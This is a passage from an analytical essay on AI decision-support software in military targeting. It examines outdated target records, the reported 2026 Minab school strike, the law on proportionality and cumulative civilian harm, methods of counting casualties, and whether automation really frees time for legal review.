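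The first entry for the warehouse at the edge of a town would give its position, its supposed function and the evidence for both. At revalidation, an analyst checks the entry against newer images and reports, then confirms, corrects or deletes it. Staff also compare the entry with the no-strike list. Specialists in civilian harm help to draw up no-strike lists, which include schools and religious sites, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026).

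Checking the target list against the no-strike list can fail for the same reason as the original entry. If a school opens in a warehouse and nobody records it, the target list still shows the building as a depot and the no-strike list has no entry for it.

Someone should then check the target one last time shortly before the strike. A pilot may be able to do this, but a crew launching a cruise missile from far away can't see the target, so someone else has to check recent images.

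An attacker must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. An old record leaves the building's current use unknown, which does not by itself trigger this duty, but the attacker must then verify the target with whatever fresh information is feasible to get. If a new image shows a playground, the attacker must cancel. If no image is available in time, the commander has to decide whether the old information is still good enough. Relying on it is easier to defend for a runway than for an ordinary two-storey building.

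### How the work grows with the list

Suppose an army has 10,000 entries on its target list and rechecks each one every 90 days. It has to do about 111 checks a day. At half an hour each, these take about 56 hours, which is a full day's work for seven analysts. If software adds 100 entries a day and nobody deletes any, the list reaches 19,000 entries after 90 days and needs about 211 checks a day.

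If the staff doesn't grow, the checks become less frequent, and the number of outdated entries rises faster than the list does:

outdated entries ≈ entries × share that change per day × days between checks ÷ 2

The division by two is there because a change happens, on average, halfway between two checks. If 4 per cent of targets change in a relevant way each year, and every check catches the change, the same seven analysts would get these results (all the numbers are invented):

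| Entries | Days between checks | Outdated entries at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | about 50 |
| 20,000 | 180 | about 200 |
| 40,000 | 360 | about 790 |

A list four times as long has about 16 times as many outdated entries.

An army can avoid much of this work by rechecking only the targets it is about to strike. If it plans to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war and each check takes half an hour, nine analysts could do the 500 hours of work in a week. Real checks may take longer, and plans change, but an attacker who chooses when the war starts can usually leave time for the checks.

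### "Where's Daddy?" and the hours after an alert

Information about a person can go out of date within hours. Israeli officers said there was sometimes a substantial delay between a "Where's Daddy?" alert that a listed man was home and the bombing. According to Verfassungsblog's summary of their testimony, whole families died in strikes that missed the intended man. The testimony is anonymous and doesn't establish how often this happened.

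If 10 per cent of the targeted men still at home leave each hour, only 53 per cent are there six hours after the alert. Once a man leaves, striking his house no longer brings the military advantage, but the expected civilian harm hardly falls because his family is still inside. A proportionality judgement made at the time of the alert therefore can't justify a strike six hours later unless somebody has good reason to think he is still there.

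A second check just before each strike would catch many of these cases, but it would take more staff time and delay some strikes until another night.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war and of the Iranian working week, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

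The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) found that at least six buildings in the compound were also hit. It found no other strikes within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, so the missiles evidently hit the places they were aimed at.

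The school building had once been part of the compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, and images from 2016 show the school fenced off with a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Brumfiel and Hurt (2026) report for NPR that a clinic at the site was walled off between 2022 and 2024. By 2018 the school's painted walls and play markings were visible from space. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing. International Business Times UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* adds that surveillance in December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard.

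The school belonged to a network affiliated with the IRGC. In *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that the school's location showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. But a school for the children of naval officers is still a school. Iran has a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible, but its failure to do so would not release the United States from verifying its target.

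The death counts differ:

| Who gave the count | Killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers | Straight Arrow News |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 in all | Reuters |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Reuters |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| No source named | more than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |

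The US government has not confirmed any of these figures, and the journalist who spoke to Fox News doubted them because they came from Iranian officials. Amnesty's count is lower than state media's but still puts the number of dead children at 120.

### Old coordinates and bypassed warnings

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the investigation's preliminary finding that the strike was an American targeting mistake. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

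An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

In July, CNN reported a more serious failure, in which senior commanders approved strikes on Iranian targets despite warnings that the intelligence on them needed updating. The warnings were in the old MIDB database and its partly automated successor, MARS. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes two of CNN's sources as saying the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied this.

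Analysts had too many records to refresh, so they began with mobile and higher-threat targets. CNN found that fixed sites like the one in Minab were a lower priority and went largely unverified, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order was sensible in itself, because a mobile launcher threatens troops and its recorded position goes out of date within hours. It explains why nobody had rechecked the compound, but not why the United States struck it on the first day without a recheck.

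Accounts disagree about how old the evidence was. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the compound was more than a decade old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the New York Times as saying the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would have shown the wall and probably the playground, so if that was the image used, somebody either misread it or never looked for such changes.

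Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Investigation officials told the Los Angeles Times that no member of that team had reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though the mission's report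 is not binding.

On the reported facts, there is a strong case that the United States broke the duty to verify. The signs were public and the site could not move. Planners had a military reason to strike early, to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but comparing two satellite images of one compound would have caused little delay. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on what particular officers knew, and outsiders can't establish that without the investigation's evidence.

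### The unpublished investigation

Central Command ordered the investigation in March and gave it to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted his report in April. Officials have since described it as nearly complete, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October 2026 that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, with no date set. The Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates. Members of Congress have proposed requiring the report's release.

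Central Command also restricted access to the interviews, according to Cohen. His sources said that commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

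### Whether AI played a part

The Pentagon has published no finding that attributes the Iran school strike to AI. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* summarises a Semafor article in which former military officials blamed people throughout the targeting chain. In May, Lyngaas wrote that AI's role was not yet clear.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the outdated record went into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and that the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

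These accounts can all be true. In all of them, the wrong label was already in the database, and no algorithm mistook a school for a naval base. It is still unclear whether Maven made people less likely to notice the error.

Maven's logs could help answer that. They should show whether the databases' warnings appeared on Maven's screens or got lost in transfer. That would also explain how commanders could bypass warnings while other staff waited for Maven to raise one. The logs might also show whether a model or a person recommended the site, and how long each reviewer had the record open. Investigators could compare that record with equally old ones that staff handled without Maven. If reviewers missed just as many errors in those, Maven probably made little difference.

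### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Outdated records contributed to mistaken strikes long before this software existed. On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that his agency had used a poor method to locate the office on a map from its street address. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still placed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer telephoned colleagues to raise doubts, but the strike went ahead. China did not accept this explanation.

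The Belgrade error closely resembles Minab. In both cases the official database was years out of date, and somebody who suspected a problem could not get the correction to the people who needed it. The CIA reportedly proposed only one target in the whole campaign, so volume did not cause the Belgrade error. Old records are not limited to Iran, either. The Decoder reports that some American data on targets in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that MIDB, built in the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual input.

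At Minab, the length of the target list seems to have made an old weakness harder to correct. Analysts had to leave some records unchecked because there were thousands of them, and commanders who needed a long list quickly had a reason to ignore the warnings. If the commanders had planned to strike 50 targets on the first day, it would have been easier to recheck them all.

### Software that flags stale entries

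A simple program without AI can lock any entry whose last review is older than a set limit. Image software can compare old and new satellite pictures and mark a new wall, gate or playground. A program could also check each target against public maps and business listings, where the Minab school appeared.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 entries have changed since the last check. A program that catches 90 per cent of the changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other entries would mark 585 of them. Analysts would need about 290 hours to examine those, instead of 5,000 for the whole list. The program would miss the other ten changed targets, so a last look before each strike would still be necessary. Image comparison also can't detect a change that isn't visible from outside, such as families sheltering in an abandoned barracks.

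After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

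If CNN's sources are right, though, the American databases were already flagging old records before the war, and commanders overrode the warnings. A lock would work better than a warning, because the software could block an expired entry from going forward for approval until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded what it showed. Commanders would still need a way to override the lock in an emergency, but the software would record who had decided to strike on old information, and why.

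## Civilian harm added up over a campaign

Suppose an army carries out 10,000 strikes in a few months, and its staff expect each one to kill 0.5 civilians, for example because it has a one-in-20 chance of killing ten people. The commanders weigh every strike honestly and conclude each time that the expected harm is not excessive. The strikes will probably kill about 5,000 civilians in total, and nobody has weighed that total against anything. Software that doubled the supply of targets could double the total without making any single decision look worse.

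No rule of IHL clearly requires anyone to judge the total civilian harm over a campaign. Lawyers disagree about how far the rules on single attacks can be used to judge it.

### The attack "as a whole"

The rule of proportionality applies to an *attack*. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) reads it as requiring the harm from a specific attack to be compared with the advantage from that same attack. The customary rule, as set out in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), also concerns "launching an attack". On its face, then, the law requires a separate comparison for each of the 10,000 attacks in the example and none for the total.

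States have complicated this reading. Gillard lists ten (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom) that made nearly identical declarations when they ratified the Protocol. They said the relevant advantage is the one anticipated from "the attack considered as a whole" and not only from isolated parts of it. The United States and Israel have made similar statements. In these declarations, the states broaden what counts as the advantage but do not mention the harm.

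Gillard would group strikes only if the advantage of one depends on the others. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little unless the neighbouring sites are destroyed too, so strikes on all of them are assessed together as one attack. Her other example is Operation Fortitude, the deception before the Normandy landings, in which the Allies attacked around the Pas de Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy. Assessing the advantage of those attacks requires taking into account the landings they protected.

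She insists that both sides of the comparison must cover the same set of strikes. An invented case shows why. An air force wants to destroy 20 anti-aircraft sites and expects each strike to kill three civilians. Its aircraft can fly freely only when all 20 sites are gone.

| What the commander compares | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One strike | One site fewer | 3 |
| The whole operation | Open skies | 60 |
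| A mixture of the two | Open skies | 3 |

Each of the first two comparisons is at least consistent. In the third, the commander uses the same open skies 20 times, each time to justify three deaths, and never weighs that advantage against all 60 deaths.

The same mistake could occur with a long list of low-ranking fighters. An army may admit that killing one rifleman at home gains it little, but argue that killing thousands will destroy the enemy's fighting force. If a commander relies on that larger advantage, he also has to count the relatives and neighbours killed across all of those strikes.

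Strikes can be grouped only up to a point. According to *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018), lawyers agree that the "attack" in this rule is something between a single strike and a whole military campaign. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE says attackers might prefer to judge the whole campaign because strikes with little civilian harm would then offset strikes with a lot. It objects that this would effectively strip civilians of the protection of Article 57. For example, 99 strikes on desert radar posts could hide one strike that kills 80 people to hit a single junior fighter, because the average would still be under one death per strike. Judging the total would protect civilians only if armies also judged each attack.

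### The Kupreškić judgment and the reply to it

The best-known judicial support for adding up civilian harm comes from a case about a massacre. On 16 April 1993, Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići in central Bosnia and massacred Muslim inhabitants. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted five of the six accused at trial in January 2000. According to the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), a summary of the judgment, the defence claimed that the attack was militarily justified because some villagers had taken up arms. In rejecting this claim, the judges discussed the protection of civilians more generally.

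In paragraph 526, the judges considered repeated attacks on military objectives that also harm civilians, "all or most of them falling within the grey area" between clearly lawful and unlawful. Even if no single attack plainly broke the rules, they thought it might be justified to conclude that the cumulative effect was unlawful, because such a pattern could endanger civilians excessively. They gave this as an example of how to apply the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under the principles of humanity in cases that treaties do not cover.

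The passage is weak authority. The judges did not need it to convict anyone for a massacre, and they used the word "might". They also held in the same judgment that precedent does not bind the tribunal.

Five months later, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia replied in paragraph 52 of its report. It called the passage a progressive statement of the law whose practical meaning was ambiguous. It argued that an accumulation of individually lawful attacks "cannot ipso facto be said to amount to a crime". It preferred to read the judges as calling for an overall assessment of all the civilian victims against the goals of the campaign.

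This reply does not fully answer the argument, because the committee wrote about attacks that everyone accepts as lawful, while the judges wrote about attacks whose legality is doubtful. If a fair-minded lawyer sees a 30 per cent chance that each of 100 attacks was unlawful, and the doubts are unrelated, about 30 probably were unlawful, even if nobody can tell which. That is a good reason to suspect the pattern. But if all 100 cases depend on the same legal question, such as whether an empty rented office counts as a military objective, then all of them may be lawful or none, and adding them up does not help the lawyer decide which.

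The committee also answered only for crimes, which have a higher threshold than the general rules on attack. Gillard points out that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires harm to be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage, and she warns against reading "clearly" and "overall" into the general rule.

Gillard herself finds little, if any, support for the judges' approach. She calls it counter-intuitive that a series of lawful attacks could become disproportionate when added together. The approach would also be hard to apply. If the total became excessive at the 6,000th strike, the officer who approved that strike would have broken the law, even though the 5,999 officers before had lawfully done the same thing. The officer might not even have known the running total. When repeated attacks cause high civilian harm, Gillard would instead ask whether the attacker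 was taking the precautions that Article 57 requires.

### Proportionality in the law on resorting to force

A separate body of law governs when states may use force at all, and it has its own proportionality rule for the scale of the response. As Gillard explains, force used in self-defence must be proportionate to the armed attack and to the aim of stopping or averting it. A state could break this rule by answering a small border raid with a huge campaign, even if every strike complied with IHL. A fully justified war can also include unlawful strikes.

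*Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) describes two gaps in this rule, although it seems the natural one for judging the total harm. Many lawyers apply it mainly to the opening decision to use force, so it is of little help when deaths mount later in the campaign. It also developed for wars between states, and lawyers dispute how it applies to wars with armed groups. They generally assume that it does not apply when a state fights an armed group on its own territory. The rule therefore applies more clearly to the campaign against Iran than to the war in Gaza.

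Lubell and Cohen record Israel's position that IHL does not require anyone to assess total civilian casualties as long as each operation can be justified. They find it troubling that the law might leave out the total, and propose a principle of "strategic proportionality", which would require the leaders of each side to weigh the overall harm against their strategic objectives throughout a war. Drawing on general principles and state practice, they present this as law that ought to develop, not as a rule already in force.

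Their proposal puts the duty on the people who can see the total and end the campaign, which avoids the problem of the 6,000th strike. It would also let leaders count benefits that the present rule excludes, such as relieving their own population of constant bombardment. A government that describes its war as a fight for survival could claim a very large benefit, so the principle might restrain small wars better than large ones.

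### Earlier damage and the next strike

Most of the disagreement is about whether past harm matters in itself. A commander who considers only the harm and advantage of each new attack will not count people killed in earlier ones. But he must still estimate the new attack's effects correctly, and earlier strikes can change those effects.

Consider a city that needs 200 megawatts of electricity for its homes, hospitals and water pumps. Four substations can each supply 100, and each of them also powers a military site. (The numbers are invented, and engineers can reroute power freely between districts.)

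| Substations destroyed | Supply left (megawatts) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 |

The first two strikes cause no blackout. The third cuts off half the city's power and may stop the water pumps, although it uses the same bomb on the same kind of building. A planner working from a pre-war map would see three other substations and expect no shortage. To estimate the third strike's harm correctly, the planner has to know about the first two. The third strike causes the blackout, so counting that harm requires no new rule on cumulative harm.

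The estimate can also fall. If engineers repair one of the damaged substations, the third strike no longer causes a shortage. The military advantage may also change, for example if the military sites have switched to generators. If the army planned from the start to destroy all four substations to silence one headquarters, the four strikes would be a single attack under Gillard's test. The commander would then have to include the full blackout in the estimate before the first strike.

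In *Deciding under algorithms*, an article on the ICRC's law blog, Geairon uses the example of a substation to show how software could help with such estimates. A model of the grid can simulate how long an outage would last, which districts would lose power, and how it would affect water supplies and hospitals. Civilian engineers and disaster planners already use similar tools. But wartime data often omit improvised repairs and informal supply routes, so a model may rate a small bridge as unimportant even when most of a district's food arrives over it.

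Some armies also leave out part of this harm on legal grounds. The Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* finds evidence in the military manuals of the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark that commanders need not count the loss of a target's own civilian use, though they must count harm outside the target. On this view, if an army bombs a substation, a flat's loss of power might not count, but the death of a patient whose ventilator stops arguably would. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* warns that leaving out damage to energy infrastructure could permit extensive knock-on harm to civilians. An army that takes this approach could disregard much of the harm it predicts, even with a perfect model of the grid.

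Lawyers raised the same concern after the 1991 Gulf War, when critics said the bombing had done excessive long-term damage to Iraq's infrastructure. Françoise Hampson, a British scholar quoted in the report on NATO's bombing, suggested changing the definition of a military objective if research confirmed the damage. Attackers would then have to consider the likely cumulative effect on civilians of attacking that kind of target. The committee kept to the existing definition.

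Housing poses a similar problem on a larger scale. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin cite a UN figure that more than 90 per cent of homes in Gaza were destroyed or damaged. They add that Israel deliberately demolished thousands of buildings in areas people had already left. Demolishing an empty house may kill nobody, so a casualty allowance does not restrict it. As more homes are lost, displaced families may no longer find room with relatives.

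Looking at earlier damage in this way solves only part of the problem, because it counts only harm that makes the next strike more dangerous, such as damage to power, water and shelter. Most of the 5,000 deaths in the opening example would not have that effect, since the killing of a family in the first week does not make a strike on another town in the sixth week more deadly.

### Constant care and learning during the campaign

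The duty of constant care covers military operations in general, so it leaves more room to consider total harm. In *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, Diamond and van Benthem (2026) argue that this duty requires an army to pay attention to the cumulative effects of its actions and to keep trying to avoid or reduce them. Before each new operation, an army would have to know what violence civilians had already suffered.

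Mental harm shows how much an attack-by-attack approach can miss. A month of nightly bombing may leave a child with post-traumatic stress disorder even though no single night would have caused it. An officer who considers only the harm each strike adds will record almost none on any of the 30 nights.

Some lawyers regard constant care as a general principle that the more detailed duties in Article 57 put into practice. Diamond and van Benthem answer that the article says care "shall" be taken and that a treaty provision should have some effect of its own, which is also Quéguiner's view. They concede that the duty requires reasonable effort, not a particular result, and that armies have wide discretion over what is reasonable, which could limit the duty's practical value.

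Even a modest version would require an army to learn from its results. Suppose staff expect the first 1,000 strikes to kill 500 civilians, and careful investigation then finds 800 dead. If deaths came in groups of ten, as in the opening example, chance alone would seldom push the count above about 640, so the estimates are probably too low. Unless staff find a more specific cause, they should expect 0.8 deaths instead of 0.5 from the next strike of the same kind, and some strikes that looked acceptable before will now be excessive.

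Here the total becomes part of the information available to the commander, who judges the next attack under the ordinary rule. No one has to decide how many deaths are too many for a campaign. This seems the soundest use of cumulative figures under existing law, but it depends on armies comparing predicted with actual deaths, which Garlasco said the Pentagon had not done properly in over 20 years.

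It still doesn't limit the total directly. If investigators found exactly 500 dead, the army would have nothing to correct and could continue attacking until 5,000 were dead. The closest reported measure to such a limit was Israel's order restricting expected deaths to 500 a day, which lasted only two days.

### How errors add up

The estimate of 0.5 deaths per strike covers bystanders. It does not normally include the chance that the target himself is a civilian, because staff treat him as a lawful target. Gillard likewise confines the rule to harm that occurs in the course of an attack on a military objective. If one target in ten is a misidentified civilian and each strike kills its target, 10,000 strikes will kill about 1,000 civilians beyond those in the casualty estimates that commanders approved.

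If the 10 per cent error rate from the Lavender sample check held for all 37,000 names on the largest reported list, 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The army did not necessarily strike them all. The error rate comes from anonymous testimony. If the sample contained 300 names, the number listed by mistake could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

The total number of wrong names is predictable even though no one knows which names are wrong. If each name independently had exactly a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the number of wrong names would almost certainly fall between 3,500 and 3,900. An officer looking at one name can honestly say that the man is probably a fighter. But a general who accepts the error rate and approves use of the whole list knows that it contains thousands of people who are not fighters.

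Errors can also be concentrated. Two programs might each list 10,000 names, 1,000 of them wrong, in a territory with 500,000 civilian adults. Of those adults, 2,000 are rescue workers.

| | Scattered errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rescue workers among them | about 4 | 800 |
| Share of rescue workers listed | 0.2% | 40% |

The second program has learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls and sudden journeys as a sign of military activity. It has the same error rate as the first program, but its errors could destroy the rescue service. More people would then die under the rubble of later strikes, including strikes on correctly identified targets. Human analysts can also share a mistaken assumption, but a program applies its assumption to everyone it scores.

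A shared flaw is at least easier to find and correct. A random sample of 300 names should contain about 30 wrong names, around 24 of them rescue workers. If the checkers record occupations as well as counting mistakes, they will probably notice the pattern, and one correction could then remove most of the wrong names. Staff can find scattered errors only by checking each file. Once an army knows of a shared flaw, it has a specific reason to doubt every listed person who fits the pattern, so its duty to verify becomes more demanding for those people.

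### Casualty counts in Gaza and Iran

Most death tolls for Gaza start with the count kept by the Health Ministry of the Hamas-run government. The ministry compiles names and identity numbers from hospitals and morgues, and adds deaths that relatives report. Its count passed 70,000 in late November 2025. The count does not separate civilians from fighters, and it leaves out many bodies still under rubble.

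Researchers led by Zeina Jamaluddine estimated the missing deaths in *The Lancet* in January 2025. They compared hospital records, an online survey of relatives and obituaries on social media. With two lists, the basic method is:

estimated deaths = names on list A × names on list B ÷ names on both

If one list has 600 names, the other has 500, and 300 appear on both, the estimate is 1,000 deaths. The lists contain 800 different people, so an estimated 200 deaths are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If it does, the estimate is too low. The researchers used a more elaborate version with three lists and estimated about 64,000 deaths from injuries by 30 June 2024, when the ministry had counted about 38,000.

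The number of fighters among the dead is more disputed. Israeli officials claimed in January 2025 to have killed about 20,000, when the ministry's total was about 46,000. In August 2025, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that in May an Israeli intelligence database had listed some 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the total was about 53,000. The military disputed the figures. Civilians were just over half of the dead by the officials' count and more than four-fifths by the database's. The database probably misses fighters whom Israel could not name, and the officials published no list to support their higher figure. Neither count shows how many people died in strikes that software had proposed.

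For Iran, the public evidence is thinner. According to the UK Defence Journal, Tollast and colleagues write that American and Israeli strikes killed over 2,000 civilians. The news report does not explain how the deaths were counted or how many each country caused. If the figure is roughly right, the strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 150 people by most counts, caused about one in 13 of the civilian deaths. Tollast and colleagues think that advanced digital systems appear to enable such harm, both intentional and accidental, quickly and on a large scale. They also find it difficult to separate the toll from the Pentagon's decision to cut its civilian-protection offices, so we can't tell from the total how much of the harm was due to software.

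Human Rights Watch documented between 488 and 527 civilian deaths in 90 incidents during the Kosovo war. Twelve of those incidents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Because the count was broken down by incident, investigators could concentrate on a few strikes and ask what the target was, what the crew could see and what the planners had expected.

The committee that reviewed the campaign noted that many complaints reported civilian deaths, often implying that someone had committed a crime. It replied that such deaths occur for many reasons, including the presence of military objectives in crowded areas. A count of actual deaths also does not show what the commander could reasonably have expected, and it combines deaths from lawful strikes with deaths from careless or deliberately unlawful ones.

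The committee did use the total as evidence of intent. NATO had released 23,614 munitions and killed approximately 500 civilians, or about one for every 47 munitions, and the committee saw no sign in these figures of a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. But a low total does not show that any particular strike was lawful. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica just as a passenger train arrived. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, which also hit the train. At least ten people died. Whether the crew should have released the second bomb depends on what they could see and how urgently NATO needed the bridge destroyed, not on how many civilians the campaign killed in total.

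## The argument that AI allows more legal scrutiny of each target

Supporters of AI decision support argue that it could let lawyers and commanders examine each target more closely than before. Staff working by hand, they say, spend most of their time gathering material and too little thinking about it, and software could do the gathering for them. Most of the support for this argument comes from people who command, build or advise on these systems, and who describe what the software should do. There is much less evidence about how armies have used the time it saves.

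### The case for the software

A lawyer reviewing a proposed strike on a warehouse of artillery shells at the edge of a town might once have received a few slides with one photograph, a set of coordinates and a casualty estimate. With good software, the same lawyer could open every dated image of the building, the original intercept, a map of nearby schools, and casualty estimates for three different bombs at four times of day.

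Commanders mainly stress speed, as Admiral Cooper did when he wrote of turning hours into seconds while people keep the final decision. A 2026 study by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, opens with his words and examines two other slow jobs, supplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's flights. It concludes that AI could make both faster and more flexible, with fewer people, "while maintaining quality and human judgement". This conclusion is a forecast based on case studies. Israeli legal writers say the army uses AI only to gather intelligence early in the targeting process, so analysts and legal advisers can still check the facts and the lawfulness of an attack later.

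In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, two Palantir engineers describe a tool their company has built, the "collateral concern check", which searches a circle around a proposed target for protected sites such as schools, hospitals and housing. It always searches the global no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, users can add other sources, such as phone locations, aid workers' reports and recent videos. Another program scans this material for civilians passing through, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each find. Users choose the extra sources, the size of the circle and the number of checks, so a unit in a hurry could search only once, within 50 metres of the target.

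VISIMO, a Pittsburgh company with Air Force funding, has also worked on a tool for military lawyers. In an early interview, it told Federal News Network that it was training a program on targeting packages, the long slide decks that lawyers review before a strike. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point who advised the company, hoped the program would direct lawyers to the information that matters and reduce their mistakes. Alex Heit of VISIMO cited an American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital. He blamed the attack on wrong coordinates and thought another review might have prevented it.

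The program was then a proof of concept, and there appears to be no public test of whether it helps lawyers catch errors. Heit also imagined it going beyond gathering facts to give the user a verdict, "this is the right step, we verified that", before a person decided. Reading that verdict first exposes a lawyer to automation bias in a way that reading a better-organised file does not.

Past mistakes suggest where software could help most. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examined how thousands of incidents had led to civilian harm. In one, a pilot mistakenly linked information about a threat to the location of civilians and friendly troops, and attacked them. A program that showed the threat, the civilians and the troops on one map might have exposed the error.

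Some lawyers go further and argue that using AI can be one of the precautions the law requires. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, argues this in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), which is about fire against enemy artillery. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders must assess the available information in good faith. She asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use a system built to reduce uncertainty still meets that duty. She doesn't think the law requires any particular technology, but her reasoning resembles Quéguiner's view that an army with precision weapons must use them where practical.

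She also attaches the conditions that units should regularly check the data in their systems, name somebody responsible for it, and decide which rank may change a no-strike list or the settings behind a casualty estimate. She expects more care from staff planning a strike in advance than from a crew responding to incoming shells. If she is right, software that saves eight hours on a planned target may also make several more hours of checking feasible.

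Software could also leave better records. When an officer confirms or rejects what the software has found, the program can log who did it, when, and what the screen showed. A lawyer could use that log before the strike or in a later investigation. American record-keeping doesn't yet inspire much confidence. In February 2024, US aircraft struck targets in Iraq that Maven had helped to identify, according to Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer. The military later acknowledged that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

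### How the saved time can disappear

A simple model shows when the argument works. A staff has 100 working hours. Each target takes nine hours to prepare and one hour to judge, so the staff handles ten. Software then cuts preparation to 0.9 hours per target. (All these numbers are invented.) The time left to judge each one is:

hours of judgement per target = (100 ÷ number of targets) − 0.9

| Targets | Hours of preparation | Hours of judgement | Judgement per target |
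|---|---|---|---|
| 10, without the software | 90 | 10 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 9.1 hours |
| 20 | 18 | 82 | 4.1 hours |
| about 53 | 47 | 53 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 6 minutes |

The supporters are right up to about 53 targets. The staff can handle five times as many targets as before and still give each an hour of judgement, or handle 20 and give each four hours. Beyond 53, each target gets less time than it did before the software. At 100 targets, the staff spends ten hours in total on judgement, the same as it did by hand, but spreads them over ten times as many targets.

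An army could also use the time saved to employ fewer people. Processing ten targets, with an hour of judgement for each, now takes only 19 hours of work, so the army could cut four-fifths of the staff's hours without reducing scrutiny. But it can't use the same hours both to cut staff and to process more targets. If it halves the staff's hours and also takes on 53 targets, each gets less than three minutes of judgement.

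The model favours the software because it assumes that preparation is routine work that doesn't help anyone assess the target. An analyst who spends nine hours assembling a file may notice that a photograph is old or that a phone has changed hands. When a program assembles the file, nobody has that chance unless a reviewer goes back to the sources. If checking the program's work takes two hours per target, the staff can handle only about 26 targets before the time left for judging each one falls below an hour.

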